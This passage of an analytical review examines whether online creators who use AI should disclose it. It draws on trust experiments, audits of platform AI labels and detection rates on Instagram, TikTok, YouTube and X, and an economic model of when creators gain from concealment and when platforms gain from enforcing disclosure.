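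The researchers repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 people and new material, including a social media post about a summer internship, and found the same pattern. In *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, Dolan (2026) quotes Molnar as saying that people can outsource their writing with little risk unless they admit to it, and asking, "And why would they?" Molnar writes in The Conversation that frequent AI users were no more suspicious than anyone else when nobody mentioned AI, although they punished disclosed use slightly less.

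### When silence looks suspicious

Suspicion alone can damage a creator's standing. Hearing that a chatbot might have written the email lowered people's impression of Alex by about half a standard deviation. A commenter who asks "is this AI?" under a video could have a similar effect, whether or not the creator used AI.

Some readers raise the question of AI authorship themselves. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* reports that 4.4% of 863 low-star Amazon reviews of bestselling books suggested that AI had written the book. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and below 6% for every other category. The suspicion might have lowered one book's rating, but the book still averaged 4.1 stars when half of its critical reviews mentioned AI authorship.

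The same paper cites research by Chakrabarty and colleagues on 14,419 self-published novels. Books with substantial AI text, none of which carried an AI disclosure, sold at commercial scale and took top-ranking positions from other books. This is good evidence that concealed AI work can succeed in a real market. It doesn't show how much writers gained by concealing their AI use, because there were no disclosed AI books to compare.

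Disclosure can help where readers already suspect AI. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers of research abstracts speculated about the text's origin when there was no disclosure. Disclosure ended the speculation and made readers trust the abstract more. Readers rated abstracts written by a person and edited by AI highest for clarity, and those written entirely by AI lowest for quality and trust. So the creators most likely to benefit from disclosure are probably those who used AI lightly and whose audience would otherwise assume they had relied on it heavily.

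### Thirteen experiments on trust

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann tested how disclosure affects trust in the person who discloses. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025) they report 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants in all, and in every one people trusted somebody less after learning from them that they had used AI. The University of Arizona gives three examples:

| Who disclosed AI use | Who judged them | Loss of trust |
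|---|---|---|
| A professor who used AI for grading | Students | 16% |
| A firm that used AI in its advertisements | Investors | 18% |
| A graphic designer | Clients | 20% |

The designer is the closest of these to an online creator. Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) includes a smaller experiment that gives an effect size in standard deviations. In it, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and saw a dismissal notice that the managing director had sent to a colleague. Half of them learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. Their average trust in him was 2.38, which was 15%, or 0.46 standard deviations, lower than the 2.81 average in the group that saw no mention of AI.

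The study had only 94 people, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.9 standard deviations. Writing a dismissal notice is also one of the worst uses of a chatbot, so the effect might well be smaller for a travel video.

Schilke and Reimann think the loss comes from lower perceived legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job in a proper and accepted way. Three of the 13 experiments support this. The warehouse experiment divides legitimacy into how typical the behaviour seems and how committed to their work and authentic the person seems. On this account, people first see AI use as unusual, then look harder at the person's effort and sincerity.

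If so, they suggest, the penalty may fade once AI use no longer seems unusual. But like the researchers in the creative-writing experiments, they measured these perceptions without manipulating them, so they can't tell whether people judge in that order.

Several of the 13 experiments looked for conditions in which disclosure would do no harm. Saying that AI only did the proofreading, or that a person had checked the result, didn't prevent the loss. The loss was smaller among people who viewed technology favourably, but it didn't disappear. A general dislike of algorithms didn't fully explain it either.

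Creators lost trust whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Any credit people give a creator for volunteering the information is too small to cancel the loss. Requiring disclosure doesn't seem to protect creators by making it a formality either, so a creator who adds a label because Instagram requires it will probably still lose some trust.

### What exposure costs

Schilke and Reimann also tested what happens when a third party reveals the AI use, for example after running the work through an AI detector. Trust fell further than it did after disclosure. Schilke calls such exposure "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned".

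*The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Jacob Long and colleagues, measures the difference between disclosing AI use and being found to have concealed it. In December 2024, the researchers showed 1,500 US adults four real health posts from the Instagram account of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Some people saw a notice that AI had generated or edited the posts, some saw a statement that no AI was involved, and some saw neither. Another group rated the posts without seeing any notice. The researchers then told this group that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for posts like these and had decided not to disclose it.

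| What people learned | Trust in the CDC, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| No AI use mentioned, or AI use denied | 5.62 |
| AI use disclosed on the posts | 5.61 |
| AI use exposed afterwards | 5.11 |

Exposure reduced trust by about half a point, or a third of a standard deviation, while early disclosure made almost no difference. The paper also reports that disclosure overall lowered trust by an average of 0.18 points, but nearly all of that drop came from people who learned about the AI afterwards.

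Early disclosure did harm the posts themselves, lowering their credibility by 0.18 points out of 7, and "edited" did no better than "generated". The 17% loss of information mentioned earlier is probably a fall in the odds of answering a question correctly, since the estimate of −0.19 comes from a logistic model and $e^{-0.19} \approx 0.83$. People got 6.32 of 8 questions right on average, so this amounts to roughly a quarter of a question fewer.

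So disclosing its AI use made each of the CDC's posts somewhat less effective, while being exposed damaged its reputation. By the time of the exposure, people had already read the posts and learned from them. Similarly, the travel creator's storm video could get most of its views before anyone notices the misplaced lighthouse, and much of the damage would then fall on her later videos. That damage matters far more to someone with a loyal following than to the owner of an anonymous account, who can open another one.

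It's unclear how much of the exposure penalty is punishment for concealment. Suppose AI use costs a source $a$ points of trust, voluntary honesty earns back $h$, and concealment costs a further $c$. Then the experiment gives

$$-a + h = -0.01 \quad\text{and}\quad -a - c = -0.51,$$

so $h + c = 0.50$. The half-point could be mostly credit that the open source received, mostly anger at the secretive one, or a mixture. Either way, most of it could disappear on YouTube, whose labels don't show viewers which creators were honest.

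The exposure in this experiment was also quite severe, because the CDC is a public body with a duty to inform people and had supposedly hidden its AI use deliberately. Viewers may be more forgiving of a creator who misread a rule about voiceovers.

### Whether a strong reputation protects

The CDC lost almost no trust by disclosing its AI use, whereas people who disclosed theirs in Schilke and Reimann's experiments did lose trust. This may be because the CDC was already well known, while participants in the warehouse experiment knew almost nothing about the managing director besides the disclosure. If so, established creators could disclose with less risk than new ones.

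Two experiments by Joel Carnevale, Anand Benegal and Lynne Vincent count against this for creative work. *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* (Carnevale, 2026) describes the first, in which all participants heard the same short piece of music, supposedly from a video game soundtrack. The researchers credited it either to Hans Zimmer, the Oscar-winning film composer, or to a first-year music student. They told some listeners that the credited composer had made it "in collaboration with AI technology" and told the others nothing about AI.

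Disclosure hurt the reputation of both composers. Zimmer's fame helped in one respect, since listeners assumed that he had relied on AI less than the student had. That should help a famous creator keep the credit for a piece of work, but it didn't stop people from thinking less of him. (The real Zimmer has said he wouldn't use AI to compose.)

The results for Zimmer and the CDC may differ because a composer's reputation depends on personal creativity, which AI use puts in doubt. People judge a health agency by whether its advice is correct, so AI use matters less if experts have checked the advice. Most creators with a personal following are probably more like Zimmer.

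The second experiment compared disclosure with silence more directly. Participants read about an advertising employee with a strong reputation for creativity who disclosed using AI for creative work, disclosed using it only for administrative tasks such as scheduling meetings, said they avoided AI, or said nothing. Disclosing creative use damaged the employee's reputation. Florida International University's *AI may boost productivity — but it can hurt a creator’s reputation* (2026) reports that limiting AI to administrative tasks reduced the damage slightly but didn't remove it. Even creators who specify that they used AI only for non-creative work may therefore hurt their reputations.

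The employee gained nothing by declaring that no AI was involved. Long and colleagues similarly found no significant difference between posts that denied AI use and posts that didn't mention it. This helps explain why silence is safe for creators who use AI. Human creators have little reason to say they didn't use it, so creators who conceal AI use don't stand out. If a "no AI" statement earned extra trust, human creators would have a reason to make one, and audiences might begin to wonder about those who didn't.

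### How other people's labels help those who don't label

Labels could make this problem worse, because someone who often sees AI labels may assume that a post without one is real. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), tested this with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each person saw 12 Instagram-style posts, mostly on political topics, six with real news photographs and six with AI-made or altered images. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images carried a label that read "AI-generated" or "Misleading". After each post, participants said how sure they were that the pictured event had really happened, and the researchers converted these answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

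| Image | Change in perceived authenticity |
|---|---|
| AI image with the "AI-generated" label | −0.091 |
| All unlabelled images, after exposure to labels | +0.019 |
| Unlabelled real photographs only | +0.024 |
| Unlabelled AI images only | +0.011 (could be chance) |

The gain for unlabelled images is about a fifth of the loss for labelled ones. It resembles the "implied truth effect" that Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020, when warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings seem more accurate. In that study, the gain in perceived accuracy for headlines without warnings was about a third as large as the loss for headlines with them.

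Suppose the travel creator's competitors start to label their AI videos, but she doesn't label her AI video of a storm. If it gets the average gain, it will seem 0.110 points more authentic than it would with a label. Avoiding the label accounts for 0.091 points of that difference, and her competitors' labels account for the other 0.019. Each creator who labels AI videos therefore slightly increases the advantage of those who don't.

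The evidence that concealers benefit is weak, though. The gain was clear only for real photographs. If that pattern holds, labels mainly help honest creators who don't use AI. But the difference between real photographs and unlabelled AI images was too small to rule out chance, so the experiment can't settle who benefits. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured whether people believed an event had happened, which may not affect how many likes an image gets.

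People in a real feed might react differently. Everyone in the experiment, including the group without labels, had to judge whether each event was real, so they were already wary. People seldom think about AI in everyday scrolling, so a label on one post could also remind them to doubt the next. Zhu and Molnar's results suggest that such a reminder could outweigh the small gain in authenticity.

### Ranking the outcomes

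For trust in a creator who has used AI, the experiments support this order, from best to worst:

1. Nobody suspects the AI use.
2. People suspect it but can't confirm it.
3. The creator discloses it.
4. Somebody else exposes it.

The best-supported finding is that unsuspected AI use fares better than disclosed use. Schilke and Reimann, Zhu and Molnar, and Carnevale and colleagues all found this, and clicks followed a similar pattern in the field test of AI advertisements. The pattern did not hold for the CDC's own reputation or for the research abstracts. The evidence that exposure is worse than disclosure is also fairly good, since Long and colleagues reached the same result as Schilke and Reimann with different materials.

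The ranking of suspicion above disclosure is less certain. It rests mainly on Zhu and Molnar's emails, where people were only mildly suspicious. If an audience is almost sure that a creator used AI, the creator has little to protect by staying silent and may gain some credit for honesty.

Concealing AI use is therefore risky, and whether creators benefit depends on how often platforms and viewers detect it. The answer may also differ for views and income. Exposure could bring a video extra attention while damaging the creator's reputation. It could also lead the platform to stop recommending the account, which would hurt the creator far more than the loss of trust alone.

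None of the exposure experiments took place on a live platform. The field studies of TikTok posts and advertisements concern disclosure, and the planned trial on Zhihu has no group that learns about concealed AI use afterwards. To measure the exposure penalty in likes, reach or income, researchers would have to reveal the AI use in a random selection of undisclosed posts and follow those creators for months, which would be hard to justify without their consent. TikTok's labels distinguish AI use that the creator declared from AI use that TikTok detected, so the company could use its existing records to compare how similar videos performed after each kind of label appeared, although creators who declare AI use may differ from those who don't. The implied authenticity effect would be easier to test, by varying how many labels people see in their feeds and measuring how they respond to the unlabelled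 posts.

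## How much AI content goes unlabelled?

In recent audits, two-fifths to two-thirds of the AI content researchers found had no label. Platforms have become better at labelling AI content that creators don't declare, but they probably still miss more than half of it. It is harder to tell why creators don't declare it, because an unlabelled post looks the same whether its creator hid the AI use or misread the rules.

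### An audit of four platforms

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) examined labelling on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. At the end of August 2026, they used new accounts to search for 20 keywords on each platform and collected 150 posts per keyword. Fifteen keywords, such as "war", "storm" and "politician", covered subjects where fake content could harm the public. The other five, such as "madewithai", were about AI itself. After removing duplicates, older posts and posts with several images or videos, they had 10,722 posts.

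Three of the researchers then manually examined a random sample of 500 posts, 400 from the risk keywords and 100 from the AI keywords. They counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs of it. They also looked for deepfakes, which EU law specifically requires to be labelled. Following the European Commission's guidelines of July 2026, they defined a deepfake as realistic content that shows real or plausible people, places or events and that a viewer might take for authentic. The travel creator's generated storm would count, although it shows no real person.

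Only 14 of the 43 deepfakes found with the risk keywords, or 33%, had an AI label from either the platform or the creator. With so few posts, the true share could be from about 20% to 47%. The deepfakes in the sample were widely viewed, with a median of 160,000 views.

Labels were more common on AI content in general. Of the 141 posts that were AI-generated or 3D-rendered, 58% had a label or a visible sign in the picture, such as a watermark. This probably overstates the usual rate, because a fifth of the posts came from searches for AI keywords, and people who write "madewithai" in a caption aren't hiding their AI use. Some of the visible signs were only a small Gemini logo in the corner.

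The researchers may also have missed some AI content, because five posts in which they found no clear signs of AI had an AI label. Those labels may have been wrong, or the AI may have been good enough to fool three specialists. If the specialists were fooled, the sample leaves out the most convincing deepfakes. Platforms rely heavily on metadata rather than on how content looks, so they may label convincing deepfakes just as often as crude ones.

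Labels on the full set of posts show who applied them and whether viewers could see them:

| Platform | Posts with an AI label | Labels visible without opening the description | Labels applied by creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 34% | 60% | 42% |
| TikTok | 21% | 100% | 37% |
| YouTube | 12% | 82% | Unknown |
| X | 5% | 100% | Unknown |

The first column covers all posts, whether or not they used AI, so Instagram's higher figure may reflect more AI content rather than more thorough labelling than on X. Two in five of Instagram's labels appeared only in the description, so many people who watched a labelled video would not have known it was labelled.

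### Automated accounts on TikTok

The AI Forensics researchers who studied TikTok search results also followed 354 automated TikTok accounts from 13 August to 13 September 2025 (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025). They found the accounts by training a TikTok feed to show them AI videos. Most of the accounts posted only AI content, so the researchers could count labels without judging each video separately.

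| Label or disclosure | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13,934 | 55.4% |
| Creator's AI label | 7,630 | 30.3% |
| Mention of AI in the caption only | 2,946 | 11.7% |
| TikTok's automatic label | 347 | 1.4% |
| Apparently judged by TikTok not to be AI | 293 | 1.2% |

TikTok requires labels only on realistic content, so the 55% is not a rate of rule-breaking. Several of the most-viewed accounts posted things like animated animals, which don't need a label.

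Creators left 17,520 of these posts unlabelled, and TikTok labelled only 347 of them, about 2%. Stanusch and colleagues estimate that TikTok's detection is 95% accurate, which is hard to reconcile with their own table.

In its report under the EU's disinformation code, TikTok (2025) counted more than 8.7 million creator-labelled AI videos and about 5.5 million automatically labelled ones for the first half of 2025. Automatic labels were therefore 39% of the total, compared with 4% among the automated accounts a few months later. Both figures could be right, because TikTok automatically labels videos made with its own AI effects, and people who run automated accounts usually make their videos elsewhere. TikTok may have been good at labelling AI content from its own tools while missing nearly everything else.

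### Test uploads

Researchers can test detection more directly by posting AI-generated content without a label and checking whether the platform adds one. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, did this with 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in October 2025. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

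Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a similar test on 21 September 2026. They used ten AI tools to make 17 files, each showing a realistic person walking down a street, and checked for labels after 24 hours.

| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
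| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| YouTube | About half | 63% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | Not tested |

Overall, the platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads in September, or 61%. Detection has probably improved, but the percentages in the table are only a rough measure of the change, because the two tests used different tools and YouTube's 63% is five videos out of eight. Instagram's increase is too large to be explained by chance, though some of it could come from the choice of tools.

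These tests also used files straight from the AI tool, which is close to the easiest case for a platform. Creators often edit their files in several apps before posting, which can strip the metadata.

### How often platforms and viewers catch undeclared AI use

For a creator who is thinking of staying silent, the relevant figure is the detection rate, the share of undisclosed AI content that the platform identifies. Rijsbosch and colleagues don't report it, but their results allow a rough estimate. If a share $L$ of AI posts has a label and creators applied a share $c$ of those labels, then creators left $1 - Lc$ of the posts unlabelled and the platform labelled $L(1-c)$. The detection rate is therefore

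$$d = \frac{L(1-c)}{1-Lc}.$$

Creators applied about 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok, so $c = 0.4$. The implied detection rate is 23% for deepfakes from the risk keywords ($L = 0.33$) and 45% for all AI content in the sample ($L = 0.58$). The 45% is probably too high because the 58% includes watermarks.

This is only an estimate, because it applies the creators' share from two platforms to all four and assumes that creators label deepfakes as readily as other posts. It also counts every automatic label as a failure to disclose, though some of those creators may have declared the AI use as well, or left the switch off because they expected the platform to add the label. Even so, platforms seem to catch about a quarter of undeclared deepfakes and somewhat under half of all undeclared AI content. Both figures are far above the 2% for automated TikTok accounts in 2025. Different samples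 explain some of that gap. YouTube's new detector probably contributed too, since the labelled share of YouTube posts rose sharply for uploads after June 2026.

Viewers also expose AI use, but not often. Stanusch and colleagues searched the first 50 comments on posts from accounts with only AI content. Among posts that had comments, 16.5% had at least one that mentioned AI or questioned whether the content was real. Such comments were more frequent when the creator had disclosed the AI use, so the rate for undisclosed posts is presumably below 16.5%. They were most frequent on posts about politics and on fake news reports. Viewers seem to have little interest in exposing harmless entertainment, such as an AI video of a cat, so its creators run less risk than those who fake news events.

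These audits all predate Meta's rule of 2 December 2026, which Hutchinson attributes partly to creators ignoring the existing requirement. If the threat of losing recommendations works, the share of AI content labelled on Instagram and Facebook should now be rising.

### What the platforms' own totals leave out

Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and more than 330 million on Instagram between 1 and 29 October 2024. The count covers items whose label at least one person saw in that period, so it may include older posts.

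We can't tell from these totals how much AI content Meta missed, because nobody outside the company knows how much there was. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) mentions "hundreds of billions" of pieces of content on the two platforms in one quarter. If that means 300 billion, and the volume was similar in 2024, the 690 million labelled items were about 0.7% of a month's content. Meta would then have labelled around 70% of the AI-made content if it made up 1% of all content, but only around 7% if it made up 10%.

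Instagram users saw the labels more than a trillion times in those 29 days but tapped on them, or took some similar action, only about 60 million times. That is roughly one action for every 17,000 views.

TikTok (2025) said in November that it had helped label more than 1.3 billion videos. By 1 October 2026 the total had passed 3 billion, according to the Taiwanese news report cited earlier. The growth could be due to better detection by TikTok, more honest creators or a large increase in AI videos. In the last case, the number of unlabelled videos may have grown just as fast.

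The EU requires large platforms to submit their moderation decisions to a public database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to filter it for labelling decisions on any of the four platforms, so it can't be used to work out how much AI content goes unlabelled. A platform could measure this by checking a random sample of its posts by hand and publishing the share of AI content that had a label.

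### Why detection misses AI content and flags human work

Provenance metadata identifies AI content only if the AI tool attaches it, the file keeps it, and the platform reads it and acts on it. Each of these steps fails fairly often. In March 2026, Indicator found that Meta didn't seem to be adding Content Credentials to images and videos from its own AI site, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. In a 2025 test by The Washington Post, no platform kept the Content Credentials on an AI video, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Rijsbosch and colleagues found in September 2026 that platforms stripped most of the original signals after upload.

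In the September test, 15 of the 17 files carried machine-readable signals when the researchers uploaded them, yet the platforms missed many of those signals. Companies also mark content in different ways, and a platform may look only for some of the marks. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that Instagram recognized some Meta AI images that other platforms didn't.

Without metadata, a platform needs a detector that judges the content itself, and such detectors miss some AI posts and wrongly flag some human ones. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 10% of 100,000 posts are AI-made, it flags 9,000 AI posts and 900 human ones. If only 1% are AI-made, it flags 900 AI posts and 990 human ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong. The platform can wrongly flag fewer human creators by flagging only the posts it is surest about,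 but it then misses more AI content.

Human work can also be labelled as AI without a detector error. When Meta introduced its "Made with AI" label in May 2024, it relied on metadata that editing software attaches even for small changes. A photograph could get the label when 99% of it was untouched by AI, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024). The metadata was correct, but the label implied much more AI use than the metadata recorded. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" within two months.

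Creators have often had no way to contest a wrong label. In mid-2025, Gao and colleagues found that only two of 40 platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, described an appeal process for human work mislabelled as AI. Only Medium said that people check what its detection tools flag. Instagram now lets creators request a review of a label they think is wrong.

### Why creators stay silent

Creators give several reasons for not disclosing AI use, though the direct evidence is thin. Some fear losing reach, as GearBriefly reports. The finance creator LeeYouk interviewed had a similar fear, but also considered the AI use too minor to mention. Many photographers evidently thought small edits were too minor to mention as well. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, which is Meta's account of its 2024 label, describes creators as surprised that such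 edits triggered the label. Some creators also misunderstand the rules, which would help explain why most of the labelled YouTube Shorts that Kuipers checked didn't need a label.

The automated TikTok accounts give some idea of how common each of these motives might be. Of 379 accounts, 38 labelled or otherwise disclosed AI use on every post, 112 never did, and 229 did so on only some posts. The people behind those 229 accounts evidently knew how to disclose AI use, so ignorance of the label can't explain why they left other posts undisclosed. Some may have been hiding their use of AI, but others may have forgotten, relied on software that doesn't turn on the label, or decided that an unrealistic video was exempt.

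Among accounts that disclosed AI use in captions, 85% did so within the first 80 characters, where viewers can see it, which suggests they weren't trying to comply technically while hiding the AI use. But Stanusch and colleagues found some videos whose AI hashtags disappeared for a day and then came back. They take this as a sign that creators think about how disclosure affects reach.

Different reasons for not labelling call for different remedies. A clearer question at upload would help creators who misread the rule, but not those who conceal AI use on purpose. Creators who consider minor edits nobody's business may have a point, and a platform could exempt those edits, as Meta's December rule does for minimal edits. Penalties mainly suit deliberate concealment, and a platform that applies them to everyone who fails to label will also punish many confused people.

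Meta will soon have useful data on whether creators leave AI content unlabelled because they misunderstand the rule or because they want to conceal their AI use. When Meta detects undisclosed AI content that needs a label, it notifies the creator, who can make the post eligible for recommendation again by disclosing the AI use, according to Harrison Dupré. Creators who had misunderstood the rule should label their later posts without further notices. Those who keep leaving the label off until Meta catches them again are probably concealing their AI use. But the threat of lost reach will also persuade some creators who were concealing AI use to start labelling it, so Meta would overestimate honest confusion if it counted everyone who began labelling after a notice.

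None of these audits shows that a penalty for labelling caused creators to stop disclosing. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that lower engagement could discourage disclosure, but they didn't test this. A platform could test it by making the label more prominent for a randomly chosen group of creators, then comparing how often they and other creators declare AI use in later posts.

Creators might leave labels off for fear of a penalty that doesn't exist. Stanusch and colleagues found no relevant correlation between a video's reach and whether it had a label, but creators seldom see that kind of data. They see their own view counts, which vary greatly from one post to the next, so a creator whose first labelled video happens to get few views may well leave the label off the second.

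## What incentives does this give creators and platforms?

Creators who use AI must decide whether to disclose it without knowing whether anyone would otherwise find out. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this decision that can be used to calculate how much concealed AI use a platform must detect before creators are better off disclosing. The model also suggests why a platform might require disclosure but do little to enforce it.

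### When concealment pays

The travel creator's storm video would lose 3,000 views if she disclosed the AI use and 10,000 if she concealed it and was exposed, compared with concealing it and going unnoticed. If she cares only about views of this video, concealment is the better choice whenever the chance of exposure is below 3,000/10,000, or 30%.

The model makes the same comparison in general terms. A human-made post has a value of 1, and an AI-made post has a value of $v$ if nobody knows about the AI. Value here means whatever brings in money, such as views and likes. Four other quantities matter:

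- $f$ is the share of its value that an AI post keeps under a label, so a 7% label penalty means $f = 0.93$.
- $k$ is the share of the remaining value that the post keeps if the platform catches the creator concealing the AI use.
- $\beta$ is the detection rate.
- $p$ is the sanction that the platform imposes on a creator it catches, in the same units as $v$.

Production costs and the platform's commission don't affect the comparison, because they are the same whether or not the creator discloses. A creator who discloses earns $fv$. A creator who conceals earns the full $v$ if the platform misses the AI use and $fkv - p$ if it doesn't, so the expected earnings are

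$$(1-\beta)v + \beta(fkv - p).$$

Setting this equal to $fv$ and solving for $\beta$ gives the break-even detection rate:

$$\beta^* = \frac{1-f}{1 - fk + p/v}.$$

$\beta^*$ is the loss from disclosing divided by the loss from being caught, as with the storm video. Below $\beta^*$, creators do better by concealing AI use. The table uses $v = 1$ and $k = 0.8$, and a sanction of 0.5 takes away half of what a human-made post would earn.

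| Label penalty | Break-even detection rate, no sanction | Break-even detection rate, sanction of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7%, like the loss of likes on TikTok | 27% | 9% |
| 31.5%, like the reported loss of clicks on AI ads | 70% | 33% |

The audits suggest that platforms detect about 23% of undeclared deepfakes and at most 45% of undeclared AI content in general. At those rates, a creator who faces a 7% label penalty and no sanction does slightly better by concealing a deepfake, but better by disclosing other AI content. With a 31.5% penalty and still no sanction, the creator does better by concealing both. The sanction makes disclosure the better choice in every case except a deepfake with the 31.5% penalty.

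These figures depend heavily on $k$, which Wu, Zhang and Mehra assume is 0.8 in their illustrations. In the experiment with the CDC's health posts, trust after exposure was about nine-tenths of trust after disclosure. Trust isn't the same as engagement, but $k = 0.9$ would raise the first figure in the table from 27% to 43%. If viewers don't punish concealment at all, $k = 1$, and without a sanction the break-even rate is 100%. Concealment then benefits the creator however small the label penalty is, because the worst outcome is the label the creator would have had anyway. YouTube's single label format may come close to this, since viewers can hardly tell who disclosed voluntarily.

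### Why measured penalties fit the formula only loosely

In the formula, $f$ covers everything a creator gains from a post, but the TikTok study measured only likes and the advertising study only clicks. A 7% loss of likes could mean a larger or smaller loss of income, depending on how the platform ranks posts and pays creators.

The 31.5% figure also combines the label's effect with the advantage of the AI content. Separating the two gives roughly $v = 1.19$ and $f = 0.58$. The break-even detection rate is then 78% with no sanction and 44% with a sanction of 0.5. The table therefore probably understates those advertisers' incentive to conceal AI use.

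Averages also hide differences between creators, who each decide whether to disclose based on what they themselves would lose. In the newsletter experiment, labelling an AI image made almost no difference to sign-ups, so $f$ was close to 1, although many readers missed the label. A creator who posts AI-written stories about personal grief would probably have a much lower $f$.

### Who discloses, who conceals and who avoids AI

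In the full model, $f$ varies from creator to creator, and everyone can work without AI at a higher cost. Creators who would lose almost everything under a label avoid AI, because even a moderate chance of detection is too risky. Creators who would lose little disclose their AI use. Those in between may conceal it, because a label would hurt them enough to make concealment worthwhile, but they could survive being detected.

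Freelancers seem to face a similar choice. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) cites research in which many workers hide their AI use because they worry about being judged. It also notes that experienced workers can sometimes present AI use as a sign of sophistication, so a person's $f$ may depend on their standing as well as on the work.

In the model, the platform chooses the sanction that earns it the most commission. The table below applies Wu, Zhang and Mehra's formulas with the settings from their illustrations: a detection rate of 60%, $k = 0.8$, a commission of 30% and a production cost of 0.5 for human work. An added assumption is that AI halves that cost.

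| Value of AI content ($v$) | Best sanction for the platform | Avoid AI | Conceal | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.11 or more | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 32% | 21% | 47% |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0% | 77% | 23% |

The exact shares mean little because the model spreads $f$ evenly between 0 and 1, which implies that the average creator loses half of a post's value to the label. Most researchers have found smaller losses.

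In the last row, the platform does best by not punishing concealment. An unlabelled AI post is worth 2, and the platform takes a share of that. A sanction would push some creators to disclose, which reduces engagement, and might push others back to human work worth only 1. Better detection also lowers the platform's profit in the model once some creators conceal, so a platform in this position has little financial reason to look for hidden AI use.

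With these settings, the best sanction drops to zero when $v$ reaches about 1.9. If AI made production free, it would drop to zero at about 1.3, because human creators would then switch to AI more readily. Cheaper AI tools could therefore weaken enforcement even if the content didn't improve.

Current estimates of $v$ are mostly lower than that. *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) used a detector to score 995,629 LinkedIn posts from 0 to 1 for AI writing. A post that scored 0.1 higher than the same author's other posts got 1.5% more engagement. If this held across the whole scale, a fully AI-written post would get about 16% more engagement than a human one, or $v = 1.16$. Much of the difference was associated with AI-assisted posts being longer and having fewer links, which authors could also do without AI. The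 study is observational, so AI may not have caused the gain, but it found no sign that undisclosed AI use hurts LinkedIn authors.

Books seem to be different. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports that books with substantial AI text made up 20% of titles in its sample but only 12.1% of sales, while books with no detected AI text made up 62.9% of titles and 71.7% of sales. Per title, the books with substantial AI text sold about half as well as those with none detected. The researchers identified AI text with a detector, so the gap is closer to a penalty for AI content than a penalty for labeling it. Less skilled writers may also rely more on AI, which would explain part of the gap.

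### Why platforms can gain while creators lose

Wu, Zhang and Mehra prove that a disclosure rule lowers creators' combined profit compared with a system in which the platform labels the AI content it detects but doesn't require creators to disclose AI use. Without the rule, an AI post has some chance of escaping the label. Under the rule, a creator who discloses is certain to get the label, and one who conceals risks extra distrust and a sanction. Creators who don't use AI earn the same under both systems, so no creator gains from the rule.

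In the first row of the table, the rule reduces creators' total profit by about 11% and raises the platform's revenue by about 5%. The effects differ because the platform takes a share of the revenue but doesn't pay to make the content. It benefits when a creator switches from AI to more engaging human work, even if the extra work costs the creator more than it brings in.

This result depends on the model's assumption that a post's value is unaffected by what else is in the feed. On a real platform, human creators might gain viewers if disclosure reduced the number of AI posts, and the implied authenticity effect suggests that their unlabelled photographs might also seem a little more genuine. A disclosure rule could therefore help human creators even if it hurts those who use AI.

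The platform gains from a disclosure rule only when AI content is moderately valuable and AI saves a moderate amount of money. In the second and third rows of the table, it would earn more by scrapping the rule and relying on detection. The zero sanction therefore applies to a platform that keeps the rule for some other reason. That reason could be legal, since EU law requires labels on deepfakes whether or not labeling is profitable. A company that has to maintain a disclosure rule but loses money by enforcing it will be tempted to enforce it weakly.

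Meta did the opposite in December 2026, when it limited the reach of unlabelled realistic AI content. Its decision doesn't refute the model, because Meta may think AI content is worth less than human content. It may also worry about regulators or about losing users who no longer trust their feeds, neither of which the model includes.

### Where the model is too simple

Wu, Zhang and Mehra assume that the detector is equally accurate on AI and human posts. A platform that detects 60% of AI posts would then also flag 40% of human posts, which no real platform would tolerate. The assumption also limits them to detection rates above 50%, since a less accurate detector would be worse than a coin toss. Three of the four break-even rates in the first table fall below that range, as do the detection rates estimated from the audits.

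A real detector can miss most AI content and still rarely flag human work. Wu, Ng and colleagues cite independent evaluations in which some text detectors produced few false positives. The break-even formula still works because it involves only AI posts. The results about sanctions may not hold, because the researchers didn't derive them for such low detection rates.

They also assume that a human creator can always have a wrong label removed for free, although few platforms described an appeal process in mid-2025. If 1% of human posts get a wrong label that cuts their value by 30%, human creators lose 0.3% on average, but those affected lose 30% of the value of each mislabeled post. The average loss would hardly change anyone's decision about AI, though the affected creators would have good reason to complain.

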